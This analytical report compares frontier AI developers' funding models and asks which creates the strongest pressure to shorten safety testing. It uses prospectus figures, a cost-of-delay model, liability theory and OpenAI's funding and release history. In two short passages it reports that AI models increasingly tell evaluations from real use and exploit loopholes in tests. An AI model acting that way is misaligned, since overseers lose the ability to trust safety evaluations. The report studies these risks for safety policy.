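# Which Funding Model Creates Stronger Pressure to Cut Safety Corners in Frontier AI

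## Funding models, safety shortcuts and how to compare them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This takes enormous computing power, which they fund in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors and customers. Google and Meta use profits from other products, mostly advertising. xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek each depend on one wealthy founder. Most of these companies have promised to check new models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, before releasing them. Those checks take time and staff, and the question is which funding model gives a company the strongest reason to cut them short.

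A company that sells only AI has no other income to support it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. A model earns nothing while it is being tested, and the delay gives investors less reason to join the next funding round. An AI lab inside a large technology company doesn't need to raise funding rounds, but its researchers answer to product managers with launch dates, and the company's leaders answer to shareholders who watch for signs that the company is falling behind.

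Either funding model could also reduce the pressure to cut safety corners. Investors in a young lab may fear a disaster more than a delay, since a disaster could wipe out their stake. A rich parent company has the money to wait, and a scandal over an AI model could hurt the products that fund its AI work. Reasoning alone cannot show which of these effects is larger.

### The three funding models

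An independent lab is a developer whose main business is AI and whose funding comes from outside investors and its own sales, whether or not its shares trade on a stock exchange. A Big Tech division is an AI unit inside a large technology company, funded by profits from the company's other products (cross-subsidy). A founder-dependent developer is funded or controlled mainly by one wealthy person.

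The table covers ten developers as of December 2026. It includes who can dismiss the chief executive, because the chief executive has to satisfy them when a safety test delays a launch. An asterisk marks an entry based on general knowledge of the company, without a filing or news report to confirm it for that date.

| Developer | Funding model | Who pays | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Shares listed? |
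|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent lab | Outside investors; sales, now mostly to businesses | Its board, whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints* | No |
| Anthropic | Independent lab (mixed: rivals own part of it) | Investors, including Amazon and Google; sales | Its board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | Alphabet, Google's parent, mainly from advertising* | Alphabet's management; Alphabet's founders hold extra votes over its board* | Yes, through Alphabet |
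| Meta | Big Tech division (mixed: founder control) | Meta's advertising business* | Formally the board, but Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on it* | Yes |
| Microsoft | Big Tech division (mixed: also an investor in OpenAI* and Anthropic) | Software and cloud sales* | Its board, with no controlling shareholder* | Yes* |
| xAI | Founder-dependent (mixed: now part of SpaceX) | SpaceX's other businesses and investors; computing rent from Anthropic | In effect only Elon Musk, as SpaceX's chief executive | Yes, through SpaceX |
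| Mistral | Independent lab | Outside investors and sales* | Its board* | No* |
| DeepSeek | Founder-dependent | High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng* | In effect only Liang* | No* |
| Alibaba | Big Tech division | Online shopping and cloud sales* | Its board; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors* | Yes* |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | Outside investors, shareholders and sales* | Its board* | Yes, in Hong Kong* |

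Two of the entries on dismissal need explanation. Anthropic's trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects and removes the majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to act through those directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. At SpaceX, only the holders of a special class of shares can remove Elon Musk, according to Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026). Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* puts his holding at around 94 per cent of that class.

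Classifying the mixed cases takes judgement. Judged only by control, Meta and SpaceX would belong together, since both are now listed companies with a founder whom other shareholders cannot outvote. This report keeps Meta among the Big Tech divisions because advertising has always paid for its AI work, whereas xAI began as Musk's own venture.

Some companies in one group also own shares in companies in another. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, both in shares without a general vote. Google therefore gains when Anthropic, its competitor, does well. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029. A large part of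 Anthropic's costs therefore goes to a rival.

A company's category is a poor guide to how badly it needs money. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the loss to bookkeeping, because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and had to record their rising value as a cost. He puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. The share sale and a private sale alongside it then brought in about $117 billion after costs, by Zinner's account, against $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due within twelve months of the end of September. Anthropic can therefore wait a few weeks for testing without asking investors for more money. However, its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, and it can meet those only if sales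 keep growing.

### What counts as a safety shortcut

A safety shortcut is a safety step that a developer skips, shortens, overrules or weakens to save time or money. The motive is part of the definition. A company that drops a test because it has found a better one has not taken a shortcut. Outsiders can look for five kinds:

- Less testing time. The developer gives its own or outside testers fewer days than they had for a comparable earlier model, or fewer than they asked for. Days are a rough measure, since better tools can do the same tests faster.
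- An overruled risk review. The people whose job is to judge the risk advise against a release, or ask for more work first, and management goes ahead anyway.
- A late or missing system card. This is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. If the model comes out first, customers start using it before anyone outside can read what the tests found.
- A weakened commitment. The developer rewrites its safety framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, so that a promise no longer applies when keeping it would be expensive.
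- Withdrawal of safety staff or computing power. The company moves people or chips from safety research to products. This can go on for a long time before any single release looks different.

There is firm evidence that several companies have weakened a safety commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model neared a danger threshold. Some of the four had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Two of the four are independent labs and two are Big Tech divisions, so the two funding models do not differ on this point.

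The panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal body for reviewing risks. That power is a weakness in the rules, but leaders would be taking a safety shortcut only if they used it to save time or money.

Most of these steps are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. A shortcut therefore usually breaks a company's own promise rather than a law, and a company that made more promises can break more of them. A fair comparison needs to consider both what the developer said it would do and what its competitors did with similar models. According to the report, models have also become more likely to tell a test from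 real use, so even long and honest testing can miss a dangerous ability.

### Pressure, conduct and harm

Pressure is the incentive to take a shortcut, conduct is what the company did, and harm is the damage that resulted. People often take evidence of one as evidence of another. The funding question is mainly about how pressure leads to conduct.

Much of what experts say about funding concerns pressure alone. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argues that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. This is a plausible prediction about a company that had only just gone public, not a record of anything Anthropic has done. Similarly, some of Anthropic's contracts with suppliers set the conditions on which it can draw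 financing, but Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

A lab can also resist the pressure to cut corners. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model customers wanted, after the company's own tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In June it released a related model, Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre for law and business at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust helped make the delay possible, but that Anthropic believed at the time that it was ahead of its rivals. The episode shows that an independent lab can delay a release, but it is weaker evidence of what such a lab does when it is behind.

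Harm is the least reliable of the three measures of corner-cutting. A company may rush out a model and avoid harm by luck, or test for months and still miss a problem. Anthropic, for example, told its investors that it could not assure them that it would correctly identify which capabilities need restriction. Counting accidents would also penalise the developers with the most customers, because their models have more chances to go wrong.

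### Why a secretive company can look better

Nearly all evidence of conduct comes from documents that companies publish and from people who talk. A developer that has many former employees, faces court cases and attracts journalists will generate more reports of shortcuts than one that keeps its staff quiet, even if both behave the same way. The panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index found that Meta undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A small number of complaints from inside such a company would therefore be weak evidence that it takes few shortcuts.

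Counting weakened pledges also favors companies without a published safety framework, because they have no pause pledge in one to weaken. According to the panel, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have no such framework. A simple count would therefore put DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic, even though the same panel gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and DeepSeek a failing one.

Funding also affects how much outsiders can see, which makes funding models harder to compare. A lab that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks at length; about a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing does so, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Google DeepMind files no prospectus of its own, and a private company such as DeepSeek need not file one. If independent labs seem to have more safety trouble than the others, part of the difference may come from disclosure rules.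 The best protection is to ask every developer the same questions and treat silence as missing information.

### Difficulties of comparison

The table covers only four independent labs, four Big Tech divisions and two founder-dependent developers. If the independent labs and Big Tech divisions were ranked by how often they took shortcuts, and funding in fact made no difference, chance alone would still produce a seemingly damning result, with independent labs in at least three of the four worst places, about one time in four (17 of the 70 possible combinations).

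The companies also differ in many ways besides funding. The three Chinese developers include one of each type. Alibaba is a Big Tech division, DeepSeek depends on its founder and Z.ai is an independent lab. All three lack a published framework, and the Future of Life Institute's panel attributed their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment. In this small group, country seems to matter more than funding source.

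Companies also change funding category. Anthropic was private for most of 2026 and listed by the end of it, OpenAI has postponed its listing, and xAI has become part of SpaceX. We therefore have to classify each episode by the funding arrangement in place on its date. A company's customers can also change while its category stays the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now bring in most of its revenue, up from around 30 per cent before, according to Perez in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. Business customers may have different priorities for a new model, such as reliability, and may accept a different release schedule.

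When a company changes funding category, researchers can compare it before and after the change. For Anthropic that comparison has hardly begun, and its research also seems to have sped up. NPR reports that in the same month as the listing METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. If testing gets shorter in 2027, either faster research or the new shareholders could be the reason.

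Finally, rivalry affects all the developers at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the contest between the main developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war". When one company releases early, the others have more reason to hurry, however they are funded. A shortcut at Google may be a response to an OpenAI launch that was itself hurried because of Google, in which case the two shortcuts are not independent evidence about two funding models. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Comparisons are therefore more useful between developers that faced the same rivals and the same news at the same time.

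## What a delay for testing costs a developer

After training a model, a developer can release it immediately or spend more weeks testing it. Each week of delay costs money, but an early release may lead to a disaster that costs much more. The calculation below compares these costs. It is this report's own illustration, and its round numbers do not describe any real company.

### How long a company should test

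Let H be the loss the company can expect to bear itself if it releases the model untested: the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the disaster would cost the company. Suppose that each week of testing, and of fixing what the tests turn up, removes the same fraction of the loss that remains. After t weeks the expected loss has fallen to H·exp(−kt), where k measures how well the testing works. Each week also costs the company c, the cost of delay. Its total cost is therefore:

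c·t + H·exp(−kt)

The company does best to keep testing for as long as another week removes more expected loss than it costs. At time t, testing removes expected loss at a rate of kH·exp(−kt) a week. Setting this equal to c gives the best testing time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

t* = (1/k)·ln(kH/c)

If kH is smaller than c, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so a company that cared only about money would not test at all.

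If k = 0.25 a week, each week of testing removes about 22 per cent of the remaining expected loss. With H = $10 billion, the first week reduces the expected loss by $2.2 billion, the tenth by about $233 million and the eleventh by about $182 million. Each week of delay costs c = $200 million, so the company stops testing after about ten weeks.

| Cost of delay, c (per week) | Company's expected loss without testing, H | Best testing time | Company's expected loss at release |
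|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $10 billion | 10.1 weeks | $0.8 billion |
| $400 million | $10 billion | 7.3 weeks | $1.6 billion |
| $200 million | $5 billion | 7.3 weeks | $0.8 billion |
| $400 million | $5 billion | 4.6 weeks | $1.6 billion |

Halving H shortens testing as much as doubling c, because only their ratio matters. An outsider who sees a company test for seven weeks instead of ten therefore cannot tell whether delay is expensive for the company or whether it expects to avoid paying for some of the damage from a disaster.

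The best testing time also depends on the quality of the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, which lowers k in this calculation. If k falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the best testing time rises to 16 weeks, and the company still releases with an expected loss of $2 billion. A long testing period can therefore be a sign of weak tests. If k falls to 0.02, any testing costs the company more than it saves.

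### The four parts of the cost of delay

The first part of c is lost sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week, or $400 million a week more than in the previous quarter. Customers can keep using older models during a delay, so only part of the $1.3 billion is at risk. If all of the increase came from new models, holding them back would have cost about $400 million a week. The real figure is probably lower, because existing models also gained users and some customers will buy later.

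Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models, however. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If rivals' launches determine when a model goes out of date, ten weeks of testing uses up more than a third of a six-month selling period. Most customers also pay by use, so they can cut spending quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) attributes about 25 per cent of revenue over nine months to the five largest customers, which works out at roughly $210 million a week. If a delay drove all five to a competitor, the lost revenue alone would match the $200 million in the first example.

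A company owes its fixed bills whether or not a new model is on sale, so they are not part of c. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceX's AI arm alone about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Such bills do make lost sales more dangerous. NDTV Profit notes that slower growth could raise the risk of Anthropic defaulting under its financing agreements. Google and Meta could cover the same loss with advertising revenue.

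The second part of the cost is harm to the next funding round. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion before it disclosed some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). No testing delay caused that fall, but it shows how much bad news can lower the valuation of a company that needs to sell shares. Raising $60 billion means selling 3 per cent of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion and 4 per cent at $1.5 trillion. This cost is large just before a funding round and small just after one. Big Tech companies can face it too, since Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale at the time.

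The third part, the share-price reaction, applies only to listed companies. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. A lower share price takes no cash out of the company, but it reduces what executives' and employees' shares are worth. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1 per cent fall is $15 billion. Managers who blamed a fall of that size on a four-week delay would put c at nearly $4 billion a week and, in the example above, would do no testing at all. They would also be counting some money twice, since part of the fall reflects sales that investors expect the company to lose.

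Finally, a delay lets rivals gain ground. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that being first can help a developer because customers find it costly to switch and the leader gets scarce talent and hardware before others do. It adds that latecomers also have advantages, such as learning from the leader's research, and that these may be larger. The evidence from the AI market is mixed. Yeni Safak reports that freely downloadable models trail the best paid ones by only about four months, so an extra ten weeks of testing would use up more than half of that lead. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks halves in six to twelve months anyway, while customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems are slow to leave. If that is right, a delay of a few weeks would lose a developer few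 existing customers, but more of the companies still choosing a supplier.

Delaying training sets a developer back more than delaying a release, because the developer can use a finished model in its own research before releasing it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to speed up the development of their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Even so, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

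The table rates each part of c for the different funding models. The ratings are judgements based on the reasoning above.

| Part of the cost of delay | Private independent lab | Listed independent lab | Big Tech division | Founder-dependent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Large: AI is nearly all its income | Large, for the same reason | Possibly as large in dollars, but other products pay the bills | Small while the founder covers the costs |
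| Next funding round | Large when a round is near | Small after a big share sale, larger as the cash runs down | Usually small | Small unless the founder needs outside money |
| Share price | None | Large | Large in dollars, though AI is only part of what investors value | None if private; weak if shareholders cannot remove the founder |
| Ground lost to rivals | Large | Large | Moderate: the parent can add a late model to products people already use | Depends on how much the founder wants to lead |

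By this reasoning, c is highest for a private lab about to raise money and for a newly listed lab whose investors expect fast growth. It is lowest for a developer with a rich, patient founder.

### What the company itself can lose

The other half of the ratio, H, includes only losses that the company would bear. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can pay only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000. He also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In his analysis, a party that is liable for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough, and more care as its assets grow.

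In the testing calculation too, a company takes less care when it could pay for less of the damage it causes. Suppose an untested model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. For a company that could pay all of it, H is $10 billion, and the company tests for ten weeks. For a company that could pay only $100 billion, H is $1 billion, and the company tests for less than one week. A company that could pay less than $80 billion does no testing.

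The best testing time depends heavily on what counts as an asset. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash in October 2026 at $131 billion. If that were all the company could lose, the best testing time would be about two weeks. But a disaster that destroyed the company would also wipe out its owners' shares, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion. Counting those shares raises the best testing time to nearly twelve weeks. Most of a young lab's value lies in profits investors expect in the future. Fear of losing that value can make the owners careful, even though the victims of a disaster could never collect it. This incentive is weaker if the lab is already failing, because its owners have little to lose.

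A large parent company usually has more at stake. A court could make it pay out of the profits of its other products, and a scandal could cut sales of those products even if the AI failure was too small to bankrupt anyone. The parent can limit its exposure by putting its AI work in a separate company. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable for the debts of a company it controls (piercing the corporate veil), but the owner may hope that they won't. Buying shares in an independent lab also limits the risk. If Anthropic caused a disaster, Google would normally lose at most the value of its stake, whereas a disaster at its own AI division could also hurt the rest of its business.

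A company with more to lose won't necessarily test for longer. If a parent company has ten times as much to lose as a small lab, but each week of delay also costs it ten times as much, both test for the same length of time. The case for Big Tech depends on the potential loss (H) growing faster than the weekly cost of delay (c) as the company gets larger. That is plausible if the cost of delay is lost sales, since people keep using a company's search engine while its AI model is delayed. It is less clear if the cost is a lower share price, because even a small percentage fall in a very large company's value is a lot of money.

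The law can raise H, but liability rules work differently when a company's assets are limited. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that a company with limited assets takes more care under the negligence rule, because meeting the required standard frees it from liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, reaches the opposite result when care costs money, as testing does. One reason is that money spent on testing is no longer available to compensate victims, so a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway pays for its tests partly with money the victims would have received.

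Compulsory insurance is another option. A company that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses the company would not otherwise have to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful the company is, but weakens the company's incentive to be careful when they cannot. An insurer could easily count the weeks a developer spends on testing, but would find it much harder to judge whether the tests were any good.

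### Harm that no company pays for

Even a very rich company would test too little, because some of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it and could not recover their losses. They might be unable to prove which model was responsible, or the damage might exceed everything the company owns. Askell and colleagues compare this to a car whose brakes fail, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. H excludes this harm because the company never pays for it.

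If the expected loss to everyone is m times the loss to the company, the company stops testing (1/k)·ln(m) weeks too early. With k = 0.25, a company that bears half of the harm stops 2.8 weeks too early, and one that bears a tenth of it stops 9.2 weeks too early. If the expected loss to everyone in the first example is $100 billion, of which the company bears $10 billion, the company would still release after ten weeks, leaving an expected loss of $8 billion, mostly to other people. If it counted the full $100 billion, it would test for about 19 weeks and cut the remaining loss to $0.8 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives a similar gap for labs in a race, each of which counts only its own share of the danger.

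The company's c is also a poor measure of what delay costs society. Sales that one developer loses to another are not a loss to society as a whole, which is another reason companies test too little. But customers go without a better model while they wait, and it may be worth more to them than its price. That loss could be large for a model that speeds up medical research, but it would justify the shorter test only if it raised society's cost of delay by as large a factor as the unpaid harm raises the expected loss.

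### What the calculation leaves out

The people who run companies have convictions as well as financial interests. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. In the example with $90 billion of harm to outsiders, a board that gave this harm half the weight of the company's own losses would test for nearly 17 weeks instead of ten. Askell and colleagues argue that motives other than profit mostly favour caution, so a calculation based only on money is a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help to make them behave that way.

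A company also has reason not to rush a release if doing so would drive away researchers who are hard to replace. This threat is strongest at a lab that recruited people by promising to be careful. But employees can also add to the pressure to launch, since some want to see their work released and own shares that gain from a successful launch.

A law requiring twelve weeks of testing would apply to every developer, regardless of its funding or the cost of delay, and fines for skipping tests would make a short test more expensive. Safety work can also improve the product, because tests for dangerous behaviour also find ordinary faults that annoy customers. If fixing those faults is worth $100 million a week, the net cost of delay in the first example falls from $200 million to $100 million a week, and the best testing time rises to nearly 13 weeks.

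Finally, the calculation treats H as known, but nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Pressure to launch can affect those judgements without anyone openly deciding to take a risk. If managers convince themselves that H is $2 billion when it is really $10 billion, the best testing time will appear to be less than four weeks instead of ten.

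## How fundraising affects release decisions at independent labs

Delaying a release hurts an independent lab more shortly before a funding round than just after one. The effect is strong only if the lab spends more than it earns, investors are free to decline to invest, and a new model changes how much they are willing to pay.

### From spending to a release date

OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which means the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. The loss excludes another $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI could shrink the loss by buying less computing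 power, but its next model would then arrive later or be weaker.

A lab cannot count on a funding round until investors have paid. In late September 2026, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. Interfax-Ukraine puts the final sum at $15 billion.

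Raising $15 billion instead of $30 billion mattered more to OpenAI than the lower valuation. Selling $30 billion of new shares would have given investors about 2.1 per cent of the company at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and 2.3 per cent at $1.25 trillion. But $15 billion covers only about four months of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, while $30 billion would have covered about eight.

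Investors cannot value a loss-making company by its profits, so they look at how fast it is growing. Labs often report their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In March 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $2 billion a month, a run rate of $24 billion, and investors valued it at $852 billion, about 35 times as much. At that multiple, a launch that added $100 million a month would raise the valuation by about $43 billion. Investors don't apply a fixed multiple so mechanically, but a good month just before a funding round is worth more to a lab than the same month just after it.

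Run rates can also mislead. In October, OpenAI put its run rate at about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion less than investors had heard a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026).

New models give investors evidence of a lab's growth and technical skill. When OpenAI (2026) announced its March round, it called the newly launched GPT-5.4 "our most capable model yet" and said the model was driving record use by business customers. Anthropic told prospective investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

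However, a lab can prove its technical skill without a general release by showing investors an unreleased model in confidence. It can also let a few customers use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. A month later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits Mythos with part of the company's growth. Withholding the model from most customers evidently did not deter investors.

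Labs can also increase revenue without releasing a model early. OpenAI cut its prices to win business customers from Anthropic. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. The advertisements are not a safety shortcut, but they show that a lab that needs money may do something it had said it was reluctant to do.

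### Staff share sales and conditional instalments

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so labs occasionally let them sell to investors at an agreed price. A sale of this kind valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Holds Early Talks to Raise Up to $100Bn*. The company receives nothing from such a sale, but a successful launch shortly beforehand can make its staff richer, including those who test models for dangerous abilities. A tester who asks for another month may put their own and their colleagues' money at risk. Owning shares doesn't stop everyone from objecting, though, and people inside OpenAI have complained about hurried tests.

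Investors often promise a large sum and pay it in stages. A payment that depended on launching a particular model would put direct pressure on the people testing it. The best-documented condition on OpenAI's funding concerned its corporate structure rather than a model launch. The Japanese investment company SoftBank set out the terms of a deal worth up to $40 billion, including money from other investors, in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised the ownership of its for-profit business by about the end of the year.

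Half of the $40 billion therefore depended on OpenAI's legal structure, and none of it on releasing a model. The year-end deadline was still demanding, because OpenAI had previously had two years to restructure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025). SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). For most of 2025, OpenAI could not be sure of half the money, which gave it a reason to avoid bad news, whether about a late model or a dangerous one.

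The March 2026 round included a condition tied more closely to technical progress. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so for now it can obtain the $35 billion only by reaching AGI. The condition rewards OpenAI for building a very powerful model quickly, or for claiming to have built one. It doesn't reward a hurried public release unless Amazon would accept the release as proof of AGI.

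SoftBank's share of the March round carried a smaller risk of this kind. According to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), it planned to pay $30 billion in three equal parts, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, and borrowed the first $10 billion. SoftBank aims to keep its debt below 25 per cent of the value of its investments in normal times. If OpenAI's valuation fell sharply, SoftBank could exceed that limit without borrowing more. An investor in this position has more reason than most to press the lab for good news, but this is not evidence that SoftBank has done so.

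### Computing contracts that fall due anyway

Labs book computing power long before they know how much their customers will use. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80 per cent of this was spending that it could not cancel or would owe regardless of use, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, this fixed portion is about $800 million a week, roughly 60 per cent of Anthropic's weekly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates published in October 2026 put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $417 billion and $807 billion. They vary because some include contracts that Anthropic can cancel or whose final cost depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

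OpenAI's plans are larger still. The Straits Times reports that the company says it is committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, which is 35 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace.

Both labs need years of growth to pay bills of this size, so repeated delays would be much more serious than a single one. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) describes a timing risk in which Anthropic cannot serve its customers if computers arrive late and pays for idle computers if customers arrive late.

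A shortage of computing power can make it cheaper to delay a model. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If serving older models already uses all of a lab's machines, delaying a new model loses few sales, unless the new model would earn more from the same machines. This effect weakens as new capacity arrives. Anthropic expects that in December 2026 SpaceX's AI arm will deliver the last of the capacity Anthropic has ordered from it. After that, a delay is more likely to leave expensive machines underused.

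### OpenAI's rounds and releases

The table lists OpenAI's main funding rounds beside the releases closest to them in time. The figures for October 2024, March 2025 and March 2026 come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). An asterisk again marks an entry based on general knowledge.

| Date | Money | Releases and reported shortcuts |
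|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces an investment of several billion dollars* | GPT-4 in March*, after six months of testing |
| May 2024 | No round | GPT-4o, with its main risk tests squeezed into one week |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion | A preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September* |
| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion at $300 billion | o3 in April*, after testers reportedly had only days |
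| October 2025 | Staff share sale at $500 billion | GPT-5 in August* |
| March 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | GPT-5.4, shortly before the round closed |
| November 2026 | $15 billion at $1.25 trillion | GPT-6 Astra in September*; the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October |

The two reported shortcuts date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI may work differently now. The earlier one involved GPT-4o, the first big test of OpenAI's new safety framework. According to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date, and members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the framework's tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The testers then fitted the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees.

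OpenAI denied that it had "cut corners". A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". In April, he and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked evaluators in advance. OpenAI held back some of the model's audio and visual features for more safety work, and says more than 70 outside experts helped assess the model's risks.

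The preparations make the episode less alarming than the party suggests, but the deadline shortened the review as well as the tests. The team had to warn the company's internal risk advisers that they would have little time to study the results. The same team member said they agreed afterwards not to do it again.

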